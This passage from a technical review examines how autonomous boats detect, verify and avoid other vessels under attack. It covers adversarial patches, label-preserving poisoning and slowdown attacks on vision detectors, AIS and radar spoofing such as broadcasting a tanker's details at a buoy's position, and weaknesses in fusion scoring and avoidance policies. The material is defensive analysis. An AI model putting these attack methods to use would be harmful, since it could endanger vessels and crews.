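| A detector of the same family but a different size | 18–29% |
| Only a detector of a different type | 5–8% |

Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 pictures. The 18 percent for an attacker who knew the exact detector is 6 out of 33, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 34 percent. The difference between the first two rows could therefore be chance, but the lower rate in the third suggests that patterns transfer poorly between types of detector.

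None of 420 attempts made a detector relabel a hostile USV as a harmless boat. If the attempts were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.7 percent, but they reused the same pictures, so the evidence is weaker than that. Relabelling has worked elsewhere. Reifschneider cites a study in which a pattern made a detector label a car as a bus in over 90 percent of trials. An attacker can also disguise the boat as a yacht or a fishing boat, which requires no knowledge of the detector. The disguise matters a great deal to a port's defenders but less to a passing vessel, which has to avoid the boat whatever it looks like.

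These pictures show USVs from the shore. A USV's own camera is lower and moves with the waves, so its results could be better or worse. Satellite and aerial images are even less relevant. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate of patterns that hide ships in such images, but a camera near the waterline would barely see a pattern designed to be viewed from above.

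In *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025) poisoned a detector of vessels, buoys and kayaks trained on video from Singapore. They slightly altered some training pictures but kept the correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The retrained detector mistook 36.1 percent of rafts for boats. Its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 64.3 percent on rafts, but only from 80.1 to 78.8 percent on kayaks.

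In a separate test, the researchers changed the pictures given to the detector. With one standard method, accuracy fell from 87 percent under the weakest changes to 13 percent under the strongest. All the attacks were digital. The paper is also inconsistent, since it leaves rafts out of its list of object classes and gives two different figures for normal accuracy on kayaks. It is reasonable evidence that poisoning can target one class and leave others almost unaffected, but the percentages are too unreliable to use in a safety case.

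### Slowing the detector down

An attack can also make the detector deliver the right answer too late. Some vision models save time by skipping parts of a picture that seem unimportant, such as empty sky. A suitable pattern can make those parts seem important, so that the model processes them all. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) cites two attacks of this general kind. SlowFormer uses a pattern to increase a model's computing load. DeSparsify also increases the load, but without disrupting the model's classifications, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss it.

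A picture that produces thousands of spurious candidate boxes can also delay the result by slowing the removal of duplicates. If the software compares every pair, $n$ boxes require $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. In a typical detector from the YOLO family, which Bauza uses, the rest of the work hardly varies from one picture to the next.

Walter and colleagues discuss SlowFormer and DeSparsify as general AI security research, and mention no attacks that slow a model down among the maritime studies they review. Designers should still allow for such attacks, because vessels use the same kinds of model.

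In the earlier encounter between two fast boats, the gap closed at 28.3 metres per second. An extra tenth of a second of computation lets the gap shrink by about 3 metres, which hardly matters. A full extra second lets it shrink by 28 metres and lowers the USV's safe speed from about 14 knots to 12.

The delay can be much worse if pictures form a queue. Suppose the camera takes $f$ pictures a second and the detector needs $p$ seconds for each. If $fp$ is greater than 1 and the detector processes every picture in order, then after $T$ seconds its latest result is out of date by about

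$$T\left(1 - \frac{1}{fp}\right).$$

If a camera takes 10 pictures a second and an attack raises the processing time per picture from an assumed 0.08 seconds to 0.15, unprocessed pictures queue up, and after half a minute the latest result is 10 seconds old. The boats close by 283 metres in those 10 seconds. A detector that discards the queue and always takes the newest picture would be at most about a quarter of a second behind, in which time the boats close by 7 metres.

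The defence is mostly ordinary software engineering. The software should drop old pictures, limit the number of candidate boxes, and attach the capture time to every detection so that the tracker can calculate its age. The limit has to keep some boxes from every part of the picture, or spurious candidates could crowd out a real boat. If the model skips unimportant areas to save time, the designer can measure its worst-case running time with that feature switched off.

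### Defences inside the model

Walter and colleagues (2025) compared several defences using data from Bauza. The attacks in these tests caused detections of objects that did not exist, so the ideal confidence score was zero.

| Defence | Average confidence in invented objects, without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Image compression (JPEG) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Adding random noise | 0.69 | 0.69 |
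| Training on attacked images | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The first two rows come from an attack that changed pixels across the whole picture, and the third from one that added a pattern to the camera picture, so the rows can't be used to rank all three defences. The pixel attack was also meant to create false contacts on the radar and AIS displays, which separate learned detectors read from screen images, so its results are only indirect evidence about cameras.

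Compression helped because it discards fine detail, such as the adversary's small changes. Even so, the average score stayed slightly above the detection threshold of 0.3, and scores varied widely, so many invented objects would still have passed it. Other researchers have made adversarial images that survive JPEG compression. Adding noise did almost nothing, as the earlier formula predicts, because random changes mostly cancel out while the adversary's changes remain.

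The bigger problem with compression is that it can also remove a distant vessel, which is a small detail in the image. The table gives the width in pixels of a 3-metre-wide boat seen from directly ahead by a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view.

| Distance | Full picture | Picture reduced to 640 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 55 | 9 |
| 400 m | 28 | 5 |
| 1,000 m | 11 | 2 |

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and simplifies each one. At 1,000 metres, the boat is barely wider than a single block, and heavy compression could blend it into the sea. Walter and colleagues consider this a much larger problem than adversarial attacks, because it affects the system's basic job. If compression shortened the detection range by just 50 metres, the fast USV would lose 1.8 seconds in every encounter, even without an attack. Many detectors also shrink their input, which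 has a similar effect, so a high-resolution camera doesn't guarantee a long detection range.

To train the detector on attacked images, the researchers generated 197 more patterns and added them to the training set, where they made up about 10 percent of the pictures. This made the detector only slightly less confident in the invented vessels, and slightly less accurate on normal pictures. A detector trained this way may also fail against patterns unlike those in its training set. Checking the camera's detections against radar and AIS worked much better in the same test.

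The 2023 Plymouth study describes further options without testing them. Some programs search for a printed pattern and remove it before detection, which takes extra time and could remove genuine markings. Certified models guarantee that changes below a set size can't alter the result, but a printed pattern may change the few pixels it covers by far more than that. Another option is to hide the model's internal workings, though attackers can often get round this by building a substitute model and developing their attack on it.

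Reifschneider's results suggest that keeping the type of detector secret is a more useful form of secrecy, because attackers' patterns may succeed much less often if they don't know it. Adding a second detector of a different type could provide some of the same protection, though it would need more computing. But as with separate sensors, the detectors' failures aren't independent if an attacker designs a pattern against both.

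### Glare, fog, spray and darkness

Camera-based detection often misses vessels even without an attack. Ingle and colleagues' detector found only 49 percent of the kayaks and 79 percent of the buoys in ordinary test images. Reifschneider found that motion blur and a low camera angle, both routine on a small USV, could hide vessels on their own when severe.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, review ways to improve what a vessel's sensors detect in poor conditions, and list rain, snow, haze, low light and glare among the causes of poor camera pictures. The review's standard model of haze is

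$$g = f\,t + A(1 - t),$$

where $f$ is the clear picture, $g$ the hazy one, $A$ the brightness of the haze, and $t$ the fraction of light that reaches the camera directly. In uniform fog, $t$ falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is 1,000 metres, defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, a vessel keeps 30 percent of its contrast at 400 metres and 9 percent at 800. Software can restore the contrast by dividing by $t$, but this also multiplies the camera's noise, by about 3 at 400 metres and 11 at 800. It can't recover a boat whose outline has already disappeared into the noise.

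For most commercial vessels, better detection in bad visibility will probably prevent more collisions than a defence against printed patterns. Fog affects every vessel in view, while an adversary's pattern affects only the object that carries it. If glare occurs in one encounter in ten and makes the detector miss an extra 20 percent of vessels, it causes two extra misses per 100 encounters. A pattern that works 20 percent of the time would have to appear in one encounter in ten to cause as many. These values are assumed, and they measure misses rather than collisions. An adversary can choose to attack in a narrow channel, where a miss may be more likely to cause a collision.

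Bad visibility can also help an attacker. In Reifschneider's simulations, severe glare or spray raised the success rate of the hull patterns by up to 22 percentage points, even after he excluded vessels that the glare or spray alone had hidden. At Plymouth, salt and droplets weakened the backdoor. These results are compatible because a trigger has to be clear enough for the model to recognise, while a pattern that hides a vessel only has to help push the vessel's score below the threshold.

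A thermal camera, which forms a picture from heat, solves part of the problem. According to the review, it works in almost all weather and is especially valuable at night, though heavy rain and hot backgrounds interfere with it. It should also be largely unaffected by a pattern that differs from the hull only in colour. The typical thermal picture in the review is only 640 by 512 pixels, so with the same field of view, a boat would appear as small as in the right-hand column of the table above. Fog degrades lidar too, so lidar is no substitute in those conditions.

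The detector reports no vessels both when the sea is empty and when the lens is blocked. On a USV like Bauza, which keeps going when the detector reports nothing, dried salt on the lens could have the same result as a successful attack. The system therefore needs a separate check that the camera's view is clear, such as whether the horizon is sharp and a fixed part of the boat's bow is visible. If that check fails, the planner should treat the camera as unavailable.

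## Deciding whether a contact is real before time runs out

The checks described so far test AIS, radar and the camera separately, and an adversary can get past each check. Falsifying all three so that they agree is harder. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) calls it crucial for navigators to compare AIS with radar and with what they can see. An autonomous vessel has to make the same comparison in software, and when a contact is close, the vessel may have to act before it finishes.

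### Matching contacts by position and motion

The software first has to work out which reports describe the same vessel. *Asynchronous Trajectory Matching-Based Multimodal Maritime Data Fusion for Vessel Traffic Surveillance* (2023) lists different coordinates and unsynchronised timing among the reasons AIS is hard to match with video. The software usually projects every report to the same moment, converts it to common coordinates, and measures how far apart the reports are.

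Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, match AIS with radar by calculating

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2},$$

where each $\Delta_i$ is a difference in latitude, longitude, speed or course, and $\sigma_i$ is the error expected in it. Pairs with $D$ above 3 cannot match. From the rest, the software picks the set of one-to-one pairs with the smallest total. The researchers tested this on 135 minutes of recordings from a ship near Zhoushan in China.

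| What the software compared | Matches that were correct, all waters | In ports and anchorages |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 63% | 51% |
| Position and speed | 73% | 65% |
| Position and course | 79% | 74% |
| Position, speed and course | 83% | 81% |

The full method also missed about a fifth of the genuine pairs, so a system that treated every unmatched contact as an attack would often raise false alarms. Accuracy may be lower in practice, because people identified the correct pairs by comparing positions and motion, much as the software does.

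The position error in the formula is 0.005 degrees, or about 560 metres north to south, so an AIS report can match a radar echo almost 1.7 kilometres away if the speed and course agree. An attacker could place a false ship anywhere within that distance of a real echo, and the match would make the false ship look genuine. A tighter limit would reject more genuine pairs, especially at long range, where a small bearing error shifts a radar position a long way sideways. The limit should therefore widen with distance.

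Averaging the matched positions creates another weakness. Liu and colleagues weight each source by its expected accuracy, which gives AIS the weight

$$w_{AIS} = \frac{\sigma_{radar}^2}{\sigma_{radar}^2 + \sigma_{AIS}^2}.$$

With the error values printed in the paper, AIS gets more than 99.9 percent of the weight at any range. The combined track was noticeably more accurate than AIS alone, so the test may have used different values. But genuine AIS positions are usually more accurate than radar positions, so any weighting based on error values favours the source that is easier to falsify. If a false report 500 metres from a real boat passes the matching test, the combined track could end up almost that far from the boat. Until something else has verified the AIS report, it is safer to keep the radar position and take only the claimed identity and size from AIS.

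Camera detections are harder to match. When the software used bearing alone, only 32 percent of its camera matches were correct, because several ships often lie in nearly the same direction. Adding distance raised this to 83 percent. The software judged distance by how low a vessel appeared in the picture, which depends on the height of the camera. From the test ship's camera, 12.5 metres up, the waterline of a vessel 1,000 metres away is about 20 pixels below the horizon, and at 2,000 metres it is about 10. With the same camera only 2 metres above the water, the figures would be about 3 and 1.6 pixels, while one degree of pitch would move the whole picture by 27 pixels. A small USV's camera can therefore confirm that something lies on a given bearing, but often not how far away it is.

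### A tanker on AIS and a buoy on radar

An attacker can make a false AIS report match the radar by broadcasting a ship's details, such as a tanker's, with the position of a real object, such as a buoy. The radar then detects an echo where AIS reports a ship. To address this, Walter and colleagues also compare the length and width in the AIS message with the size of the echo in the Plymouth study. A classifier trained on matched contacts then labels each pair of AIS message and radar echo as plausible or anomalous.

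The size comparison works best at short range, because radar smears a small object across the width of its beam. With an assumed beam width of 2 degrees, a buoy 5 kilometres away appears about 175 metres wide, the length of many cargo ships. At 1 kilometre it appears 35 metres wide. In clear weather a camera could settle the question sooner. With the 3,840-pixel camera in the earlier example, a 250-metre tanker seen side-on at 5 kilometres would be about 170 pixels long, and a 3-metre buoy about 2.

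How strongly a blank radar scan at the reported position counts against a vessel's existence also depends on the vessel's claimed size. Suppose radar would detect a real tanker on 99 percent of scans and a small plastic boat on 30 percent, and that clutter appears in any given spot on 10 percent. One blank scan then divides the odds that the tanker exists by 90, but the odds for the boat by only about 1.3. Likewise, a large radar echo with no AIS report is suspicious, but a small one is normal.

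If a broadcast reports a tanker where there is only a buoy, the vessel can still hit the buoy. A system should therefore estimate separately whether an object is there and whether its claimed identity is true, and a size mismatch should lower only the identity estimate. If one score covers both, an attacker can broadcast a tanker's details from the position of a real fishing boat and lower the system's estimate that the boat is there.

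### The Plymouth scoring rule

Walter and colleagues call their approach Data Fusion Cyber Resilience, or DFCR. They built it with recordings that the USV Bauza made off Plymouth on several days between 2022 and 2024. Each contact starts with the confidence score $C_0$ from the camera, radar or AIS detector, and three checks then adjust it:

$$C = C_0 + \delta_1 s_1 + \delta_2 s_2 + \delta_3 s_3,$$

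limited to the range from 0 to 1. The checks are whether other sensors report the contact, whether the positions agree, and whether details such as size agree. Each $s$ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and the developer chooses the adjustments $\delta$. The paper gives 0.3 as an example.

The false tanker's AIS contact passes the sensor and position checks but fails the size check. If it starts at 0.7 and every adjustment is 0.3, the formula gives $0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 - 0.3 = 1.0$. The paper's pseudocode caps the score at 1.0 after every step, which gives 0.7. Neither result is lower than the starting score. The size adjustment has to outweigh the others, and anyone assessing such a system should ask for its actual values and test this case with them.

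A small boat without AIS has the opposite problem. If the missing AIS report counts as failing both the sensor and size checks, a radar score of 0.7 falls to 0.4 even if the position check passes, and to 0 if it fails. Walter and colleagues intend the penalty to apply only when a matching report is expected, so the result depends on how well the software judges when to expect one.

### What the four experiments found

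The study measured the average squared difference between each score and the ideal score, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a fake one, so lower values are better.

| Experiment | Detectors alone | With DFCR | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine contacts, no attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | none |
| Pixel changes that create false contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
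| Patterns that create false camera contacts | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 (training on attacked images) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0 | none |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | none |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | none |

With no attack, the cross-checks raised the average score for genuine contacts in 300 scenes from 0.62 to 0.75. They also made the scores more spread out, and the reported range implies that at least one was 0.23 or lower. The detectors alone report nothing below 0.3, so the cross-checks pushed at least one genuine contact below the original detection threshold. The paper does not identify the contact or explain the low score.

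The pixel changes, tested in 100 scenes, targeted the radar and AIS detectors together. DFCR lowered the average score for the invented contacts only to 0.54, which was still well above the threshold, and was less effective than JPEG compression. DFCR probably did poorly because false contacts on both displays can sometimes confirm each other.

The camera patterns fooled only the camera detector, so no radar or AIS contact matched the invented vessels, and DFCR reduced every score to zero. Walter and colleagues think the missing matches explain most of this result. They suggest that DFCR could also help against patterns that hide a vessel, but they did not test this.

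The headline claim of up to a 100 percent improvement against spoofing holds for a single false contact. With three, the improvement was 20 percent and the average score was still 0.69. With five, the improvement was 29 percent. Walter and colleagues argue that more contacts give the checks more information, which fits the rise from three to five but not the drop from one to three. Each test used 100 examples, so chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The false contacts may have matched one another here too.

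The attackers optimised their changes against the individual detectors rather than the combined score, and they did not try to satisfy the position and size checks. A fair test would give attackers the scoring rule and let them try to defeat it. The study also assumes that matching radar and AIS deceptions are very difficult to produce, but the network attack described earlier produced both with the same software.

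The researchers also didn't measure how long the system takes to reach a decision. They report only computing time, which rose from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds on average. At the 28.3 metres per second of the earlier encounter between two fast boats, the extra time corresponds to about 5 metres. The experiments scored still scenes, so they don't show how many sweeps or pictures it takes for a score to settle. Floods of contacts could overload the matching software, a problem Walter and colleagues leave to future work. Their system only displays its score to a remote operator, so the results don't show how a vessel would steer with it.

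### How many scans certainty takes

A sequential test can fill in part of what the study left out. After each radar scan, the system adds the logarithm of a ratio to a running total:

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{real})}{P(x_i \mid \text{false})},$$

where $x_i$ records whether the contact appeared on scan $i$. The system accepts the contact when the total reaches an upper limit, rejects it at a lower limit, and otherwise waits for another scan. For error rates of 1 percent in each direction, the limits are about ±4.6.

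Suppose a real target appears on 80 percent of scans and a false one on 10 percent. Each appearance adds $\ln 8 = 2.08$ to the log-likelihood ratio, and each blank scan subtracts 1.50. A real target adds an average of 1.36 per scan, so accepting it takes an average of about 3.3 scans by the standard approximation. At 2.5 seconds per scan, that is about 8 seconds, during which the two fast boats close by about 230 metres. Rejecting a false target takes an average of about 3.9 scans.

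Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Software therefore can't lower that average using the same yes-or-no results, but a sensor that supplies more information on each scan can.

The approximation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the total stops exactly on the limit. Two appearances bring the total to 4.16, just short of the limit, so the test needs a third. Adding up every possible sequence gives an average of 4.1 scans, or about 10 seconds and 290 metres, with error rates below half a percent. The test accepts a target most quickly after three appearances in three or four scans, which matches the three-in-four rule from *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*. At these detection rates, that rule is close to the best possible. Its main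 disadvantage is that it discards old scans when a sequence fails, while the sequential test keeps them in the total.

About 18 percent of real targets need six scans or more, which takes at least 15 seconds. The fast boats in the earlier example collide 14 seconds after detection, and planning, steering and the manoeuvre itself leave the USV only 3.6 of those seconds for scanning, enough for one scan. Even the average of 4.1 scans would therefore take too long. The two cargo ships in the earlier example, by contrast, close by only about 160 metres during 4.1 scans.

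Some evidence takes longer to accumulate. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recognizes transmitters by their slight hardware imperfections, using real AIS signals recorded in the Istanbul Strait over 13 days. The system learns the imperfections of known vessels' transmitters and compares later messages with them. At least ten days after the learning stage, it detected 86 percent of unknown transmitters within 50 messages, with a median delay of 16.4 messages (roughly half a minute to three minutes). It also raised false alarms on about 5 percent of the 50-message samples from known vessels. A lower alarm threshold cut the delay to 5.8 messages but raised the false alarm rate to 14 percent.

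A ship with several minutes to decide could use such a check, but the USV in the example could not. The method also needs earlier recordings of each genuine vessel, so a genuine ship on its first visit looks like an unknown transmitter. The experiment used a fixed receiver on shore and did not include an attacker who imitates another transmitter's imperfections.

### Why repeated scans don't expose an attacker

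The 3.3-scan calculation assumes that scans are independent, which is the usual starting assumption in the theory (*The sequential probability ratio test*, 2003). If a false contact appears at random on 10 percent of scans, the chance that it appears on three given scans in a row is one in a thousand. But an attacker who can create an echo once can usually create it again on the next sweep, so three appearances in a row are barely less likely than one.

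The table shows how much consecutive appearances multiply the odds that a contact is real. The last column assumes that one false contact in 100 comes from an attacker who repeats the echo on every scan, and that the rest are random.

| Consecutive appearances | All false contacts random | One in 100 from an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 512 | 47 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 41 |

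If an attacker may be faking echoes, the evidence that a contact is real stops improving after three appearances. It even weakens slightly, because a real target would probably have missed a scan by then. More scans help rule out waves and rain, but an attacker can repeat the echo on every scan. A different kind of measurement, such as a camera picture on the same bearing or a check of where the AIS signal came from, is then more useful than another scan.

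The assumptions can also fail without an attacker. In the Istanbul data, the theory guaranteed an average of at least 21,000 messages between false alarms at one setting, provided that messages were independent and the transmitters' behaviour had not changed. Abdul Razak and colleagues measured about 108. They restored a usable false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold with recent traffic, but an attacker who transmits while that traffic is being collected can distort the new setting. A navigation system also needs its false-alarm rate measured in the waters where it will operate.

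### Acting on an unverified contact

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) names the time needed to reach a decision as the main drawback of the sequential test. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, showed that for many kinds of uncertain deadline, the best policy is to require less evidence as time passes. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a fixed deadline and a fixed limit on false alarms, where the goal is to detect as many real cases as possible by the deadline and an early answer has no extra value. The problem then reduces to choosing the best test for the number of observations available at the deadline.

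Neither result takes account of the fact that a collision costs far more than an unnecessary turn. Let $p$ be the probability that the contact is real. Let $B$ be the loss that a manoeuvre prevents if the contact is real, and $F$ the loss it causes if the contact is false. The expected cost of ignoring a real contact is then $pB$, and that of avoiding a false one is $(1-p)F$. The vessel should manoeuvre when the cost of ignoring is greater, which means when

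$$p > \frac{F}{F + B}.$$

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless turn in open water, the vessel should turn at the deadline whenever the probability that the contact is real exceeds about 0.1 percent. Almost any contact meets that threshold, so waiting for 99 percent certainty would be a serious mistake.

The probability comes from the scans and from how common real contacts are. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the formula

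$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{P_{fa}}{P_d}\right)^{N_+}\left(\frac{1-P_{fa}}{1-P_d}\right)^{N_-}\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - 1\right)},$$

where $P_d$ and $P_{fa}$ are the chances that a real and a false target appear on a scan, $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the appearances and blank scans, and $p_0$ is the probability before any scans. Its usual starting value is 0.5, which with the rates above gives 89 percent after one appearance. If only one in 100 potential contacts is real, one appearance gives 7.5 percent and two give 39 percent. The starting value matters a great deal when there is time for only one scan, so it should come from recorded traffic. An active attacker makes even that record unreliable.

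The next table compares three responses to a contact that has appeared once, with $p$ at 7.5 percent. The costs are invented, with a collision or grounding set at 1,000.

| Response | Cost if the contact is real | Cost if it is false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 1,000 | 0 | 75 |
| Turn towards a shoal, with a 20% risk of grounding | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Slow down and turn into open water | 20 | 1 | 2.4 |

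If the only choices are to hold course or turn towards the shoal, the vessel should turn only if $p$ is above 20 percent. That means holding course after one appearance and turning after two, if there is time for a second scan. Slowing down and turning into open water is far better than either, and is the best choice for any $p$ above about 0.1 percent. When such a manoeuvre exists, the system doesn't need to establish whether the contact is real, and an attacker gains much less by influencing the estimate of $p$. The planner should therefore look for a manoeuvre that is safe in both cases before the system spends time on verification.

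The system can keep collecting evidence while there is time for both another scan and a safe manoeuvre. At the last scan that leaves time for a safe manoeuvre, it should choose the response with the lowest expected loss, even if the sensors still disagree. Acting sooner is sometimes better, since a small early turn is often less disruptive than a hard late one.

### How an adversary exploits a fixed policy

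If a vessel avoids every contact, an attacker can steer it with invented ships, as the simulations described earlier showed. The penalty for a needless turn is 1 only in open water. After several false contacts the vessel may be close to the shoal, where the penalty for the next turn is 200. The system therefore has to recalculate $F$ from the vessel's current position and include the room that each turn uses up. It should also track how far unverified contacts have moved the vessel from its planned route, because a long series of detours in the same direction is evidence of an attack.

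If a vessel waits for proof that a contact is real, an attacker can prolong the wait. A hostile boat can switch off its AIS so that no second source matches it at long range, or an attacker can broadcast conflicting details from the boat's position. The fast boats get another 71 metres closer during each extra sweep the system spends on the conflict. If the scoring rule penalises disagreement, the conflicting broadcasts can also lower a real boat's score until the planner ignores it.

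Fixed limits on how each source can influence the ship's decisions would reduce both weaknesses. An object that radar or the camera still detects at the deadline should count as an obstacle, whatever AIS reports. A ship that appears only on AIS, at a range where radar should easily detect it, could justify a minor turn into open water but never a turn towards a charted danger. A small boat that appears only on AIS deserves more caution, because radar may have missed it. A contradiction between sources should never extend the deadline.

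## Choosing a manoeuvre at short notice

Once the system has decided which contacts to treat as real, it must choose a course and speed. A route around a headland takes many minutes to sail, while a boat that turns suddenly may leave only a few seconds to respond. Designers therefore often split the work between planners with different time horizons.

### Why one planner is not enough

A planner that looks far ahead has too many sequences of courses to test one by one. If it chooses among five courses every 20 seconds, it has 625 possible sequences over 80 seconds, but about 3.8 trillion over six minutes.

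Long-range planners avoid this by starting with one trajectory and improving it in small steps. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, explain that this search can handle large problems but sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution or finds none. A planner that tests a short, fixed list of manoeuvres is more reliable, but can't plan as far ahead. Eriksen and colleagues combined both kinds of planner in a three-layer system for the Telemetron, the 35-knot research boat mentioned earlier.

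| Layer | Looks ahead | Runs | Time for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | The whole trip (12 to 24 minutes in their simulations) | Before departure, or when a new fixed obstacle appears | No tight limit |
| COLREGs planner | 6 minutes | Every 60 seconds | Must fit within the 60 seconds |
| Short-term planner | 80 seconds | Every 5 seconds | About 0.4 seconds |

The route planner finds the shortest path around fixed obstacles and then adjusts it to save energy. It ignores other vessels, so it can finish before departure.

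The COLREGs planner follows this route and puts each nearby vessel in one of six categories: safe, overtaking, head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency. A vessel is no longer classed as safe when its closest point of approach is under 900 metres and less than 270 seconds away. The planner favours a single large change of course over several small ones, as the rules require. If it finds no new solution, it reuses the previous one, and the short-term planner handles whatever that solution misses.

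The system avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, including one in which two vessels suddenly made dangerous turns nearby. However, the simulations gave it the exact position, course and speed of every vessel.

The 60-second interval is a weakness for fast craft. A vessel enters the emergency category when it is less than 20 seconds from coming too close, but the COLREGs planner updates the categories only once a minute, so an emergency can begin and end between updates. The two fast boats in the earlier example close at 1,700 metres a minute, so a boat first detected at 400 metres would usually reach the USV before the next update. Anyone assessing a fast USV should test how well the short-term planner follows the COLREGs on its own.

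Eriksen and colleagues also suggest that the COLREGs planner could use AIS data, which are less noisy than radar tracks, although they acknowledge that AIS has reliability problems. Where attacks are likely, this would let attackers use invented ships to influence the layer that enforces the rules.

### Velocity obstacles

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a vessel collide with another if both then held their course and speed. A planner can calculate it very quickly:

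1. Draw a circle around the other vessel with a radius equal to the required clearance $R$.
2. For each velocity the vessel could adopt, subtract the other vessel's velocity to get the relative velocity $w = v_{own} - v_{other}$.
3. Reject the velocity if $w$ points into the circle. If $r$ is the line to the other vessel, this happens when the angle between $w$ and $r$ is less than $\arcsin(R/|r|)$.
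4. Repeat for every other vessel, and choose the remaining velocity closest to the planned one.

To follow the COLREGs, the planner can also reject velocities that pass another vessel on the wrong side.

In the head-on encounter, the 35-knot USV needs the following turns to clear the 20-knot boat by 50 metres, assuming that the USV turns instantly and keeps its speed.

| Distance between the boats | Time to collision | Smallest sufficient turn |
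|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 14 s | 11° |
| 200 m | 7 s | 23° |
| 100 m | 3.5 s | 47° |
| 60 m | 2.1 s | 85° |

No real boat can turn 85 degrees instantly, so the last row is unachievable, and a planner has to limit its choices to velocities the hull can reach in time. The 11-degree turn is enough to avoid a collision, but the other crew may not notice it, so the planner also needs a minimum turn.

The result depends on the other vessel's estimated velocity, because an error in that estimate shifts the set of rejected velocities by the same amount. If the USV turns 15 degrees at 400 metres, it should pass 66 metres from the boat. If the boat is moving sideways at 2 metres per second in the direction of the turn and the tracker has missed this, they pass only 38 metres apart. An attacker who can falsify a reported velocity can cause the same error.

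The method has worked at sea. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control* (Lin, Szenher and colleagues, 2024) describes field tests by Kuwata and colleagues with one autonomous boat and several manually driven ones, in an area about a kilometre across. It notes that the tests did not cover crowded water with several autonomous boats.

### Short-horizon predictive control

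Predictive control simulates how the vessel would move, so it does not have to assume that the vessel turns instantly. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (Eriksen and Breivik, 2019) describes the planner that forms the lowest layer of the system above.

On each run, the planner builds a tree of possible manoeuvres. It starts with the 25 combinations of five speed changes and five course changes. Each combination takes 5 seconds, and the boat then holds a steady course until 20 seconds have passed. The planner then adds three possible course changes for the next 30 seconds and three more for the last 30. This gives 225 trajectories, all within the boat's limits of acceleration and turning.

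The planner then gives each trajectory a penalty, which increases if the trajectory strays from the planned route or comes close to fixed obstacles or other vessels. The zones around other vessels are larger on the sides where passing would break the COLREGs, so the boat can still pass on the wrong side, but only with more room. A further penalty for changing the previous plan stops the boat from reacting to every small error in the radar track. The boat starts on the trajectory with the lowest total penalty, and the planner repeats the process 5 seconds later.

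Eriksen and Breivik tested this on the Telemetron in a Norwegian fjord in September 2018. Radar tracked a 12-metre converted lifeboat travelling at a steady 5 knots, and the software added imaginary fixed obstacles.

| Encounter | Telemetron's planned speed | Closest distance to the lifeboat |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 5 m/s | 167 m |
| Crossing | 5 m/s | 76 m |
| Overtaking | 8 m/s | 145 m |

The Telemetron turned the way the COLREGs require in the head-on and crossing encounters. These trials show that the method works with real radar data, but the speeds were low and the lifeboat never turned unexpectedly. The two vessels closed head-on at about 7.6 metres per second, roughly a quarter of the 28.3 in the fast-boat example.

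At 28.3 metres per second, waiting up to 5 seconds for the planner's next run uses up as much as 141 metres. Each run takes only 0.4 seconds to compute, so the planner could run after every 2.5-second radar sweep, which would halve that distance. Running it more often than that would help little without a faster sensor. According to Eriksen and Breivik, detecting and tracking the other vessel already accounts for most of the system's delay.

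The trials also showed why a short-term planner needs a second planner that looks further ahead. With only fixed obstacles present, the boat turned to starboard and then had to pass through a narrow gap. Turning to port would probably have been better, but the gap was beyond the 80-second horizon when the planner selected the turn.

### Slowing down along the planned path

The lake vessel *Solgenia*, whose timetable slows near obstacles, shows how a much simpler method handles an obstacle that appears close by. Its software predicts the smallest distance $d$ to any obstacle over the next 15 seconds. Below 40 metres, the timetable runs at

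$$\frac{d - 15}{25}$$

of its normal rate, and below 15 metres it stops. At 25 metres, for example, it runs at 40 percent.

If an obstacle suddenly appears within 15 metres, the timetable stops immediately, which makes the planned trajectory physically impossible for the boat. The controller follows it as closely as the boat's dynamics allow, usually by braking hard, but the method does not guarantee that the boat stops in time. The designers argue that most obstacles come into view at a distance and approach gradually, which is reasonable on a lake but not when someone is trying to surprise the vessel.

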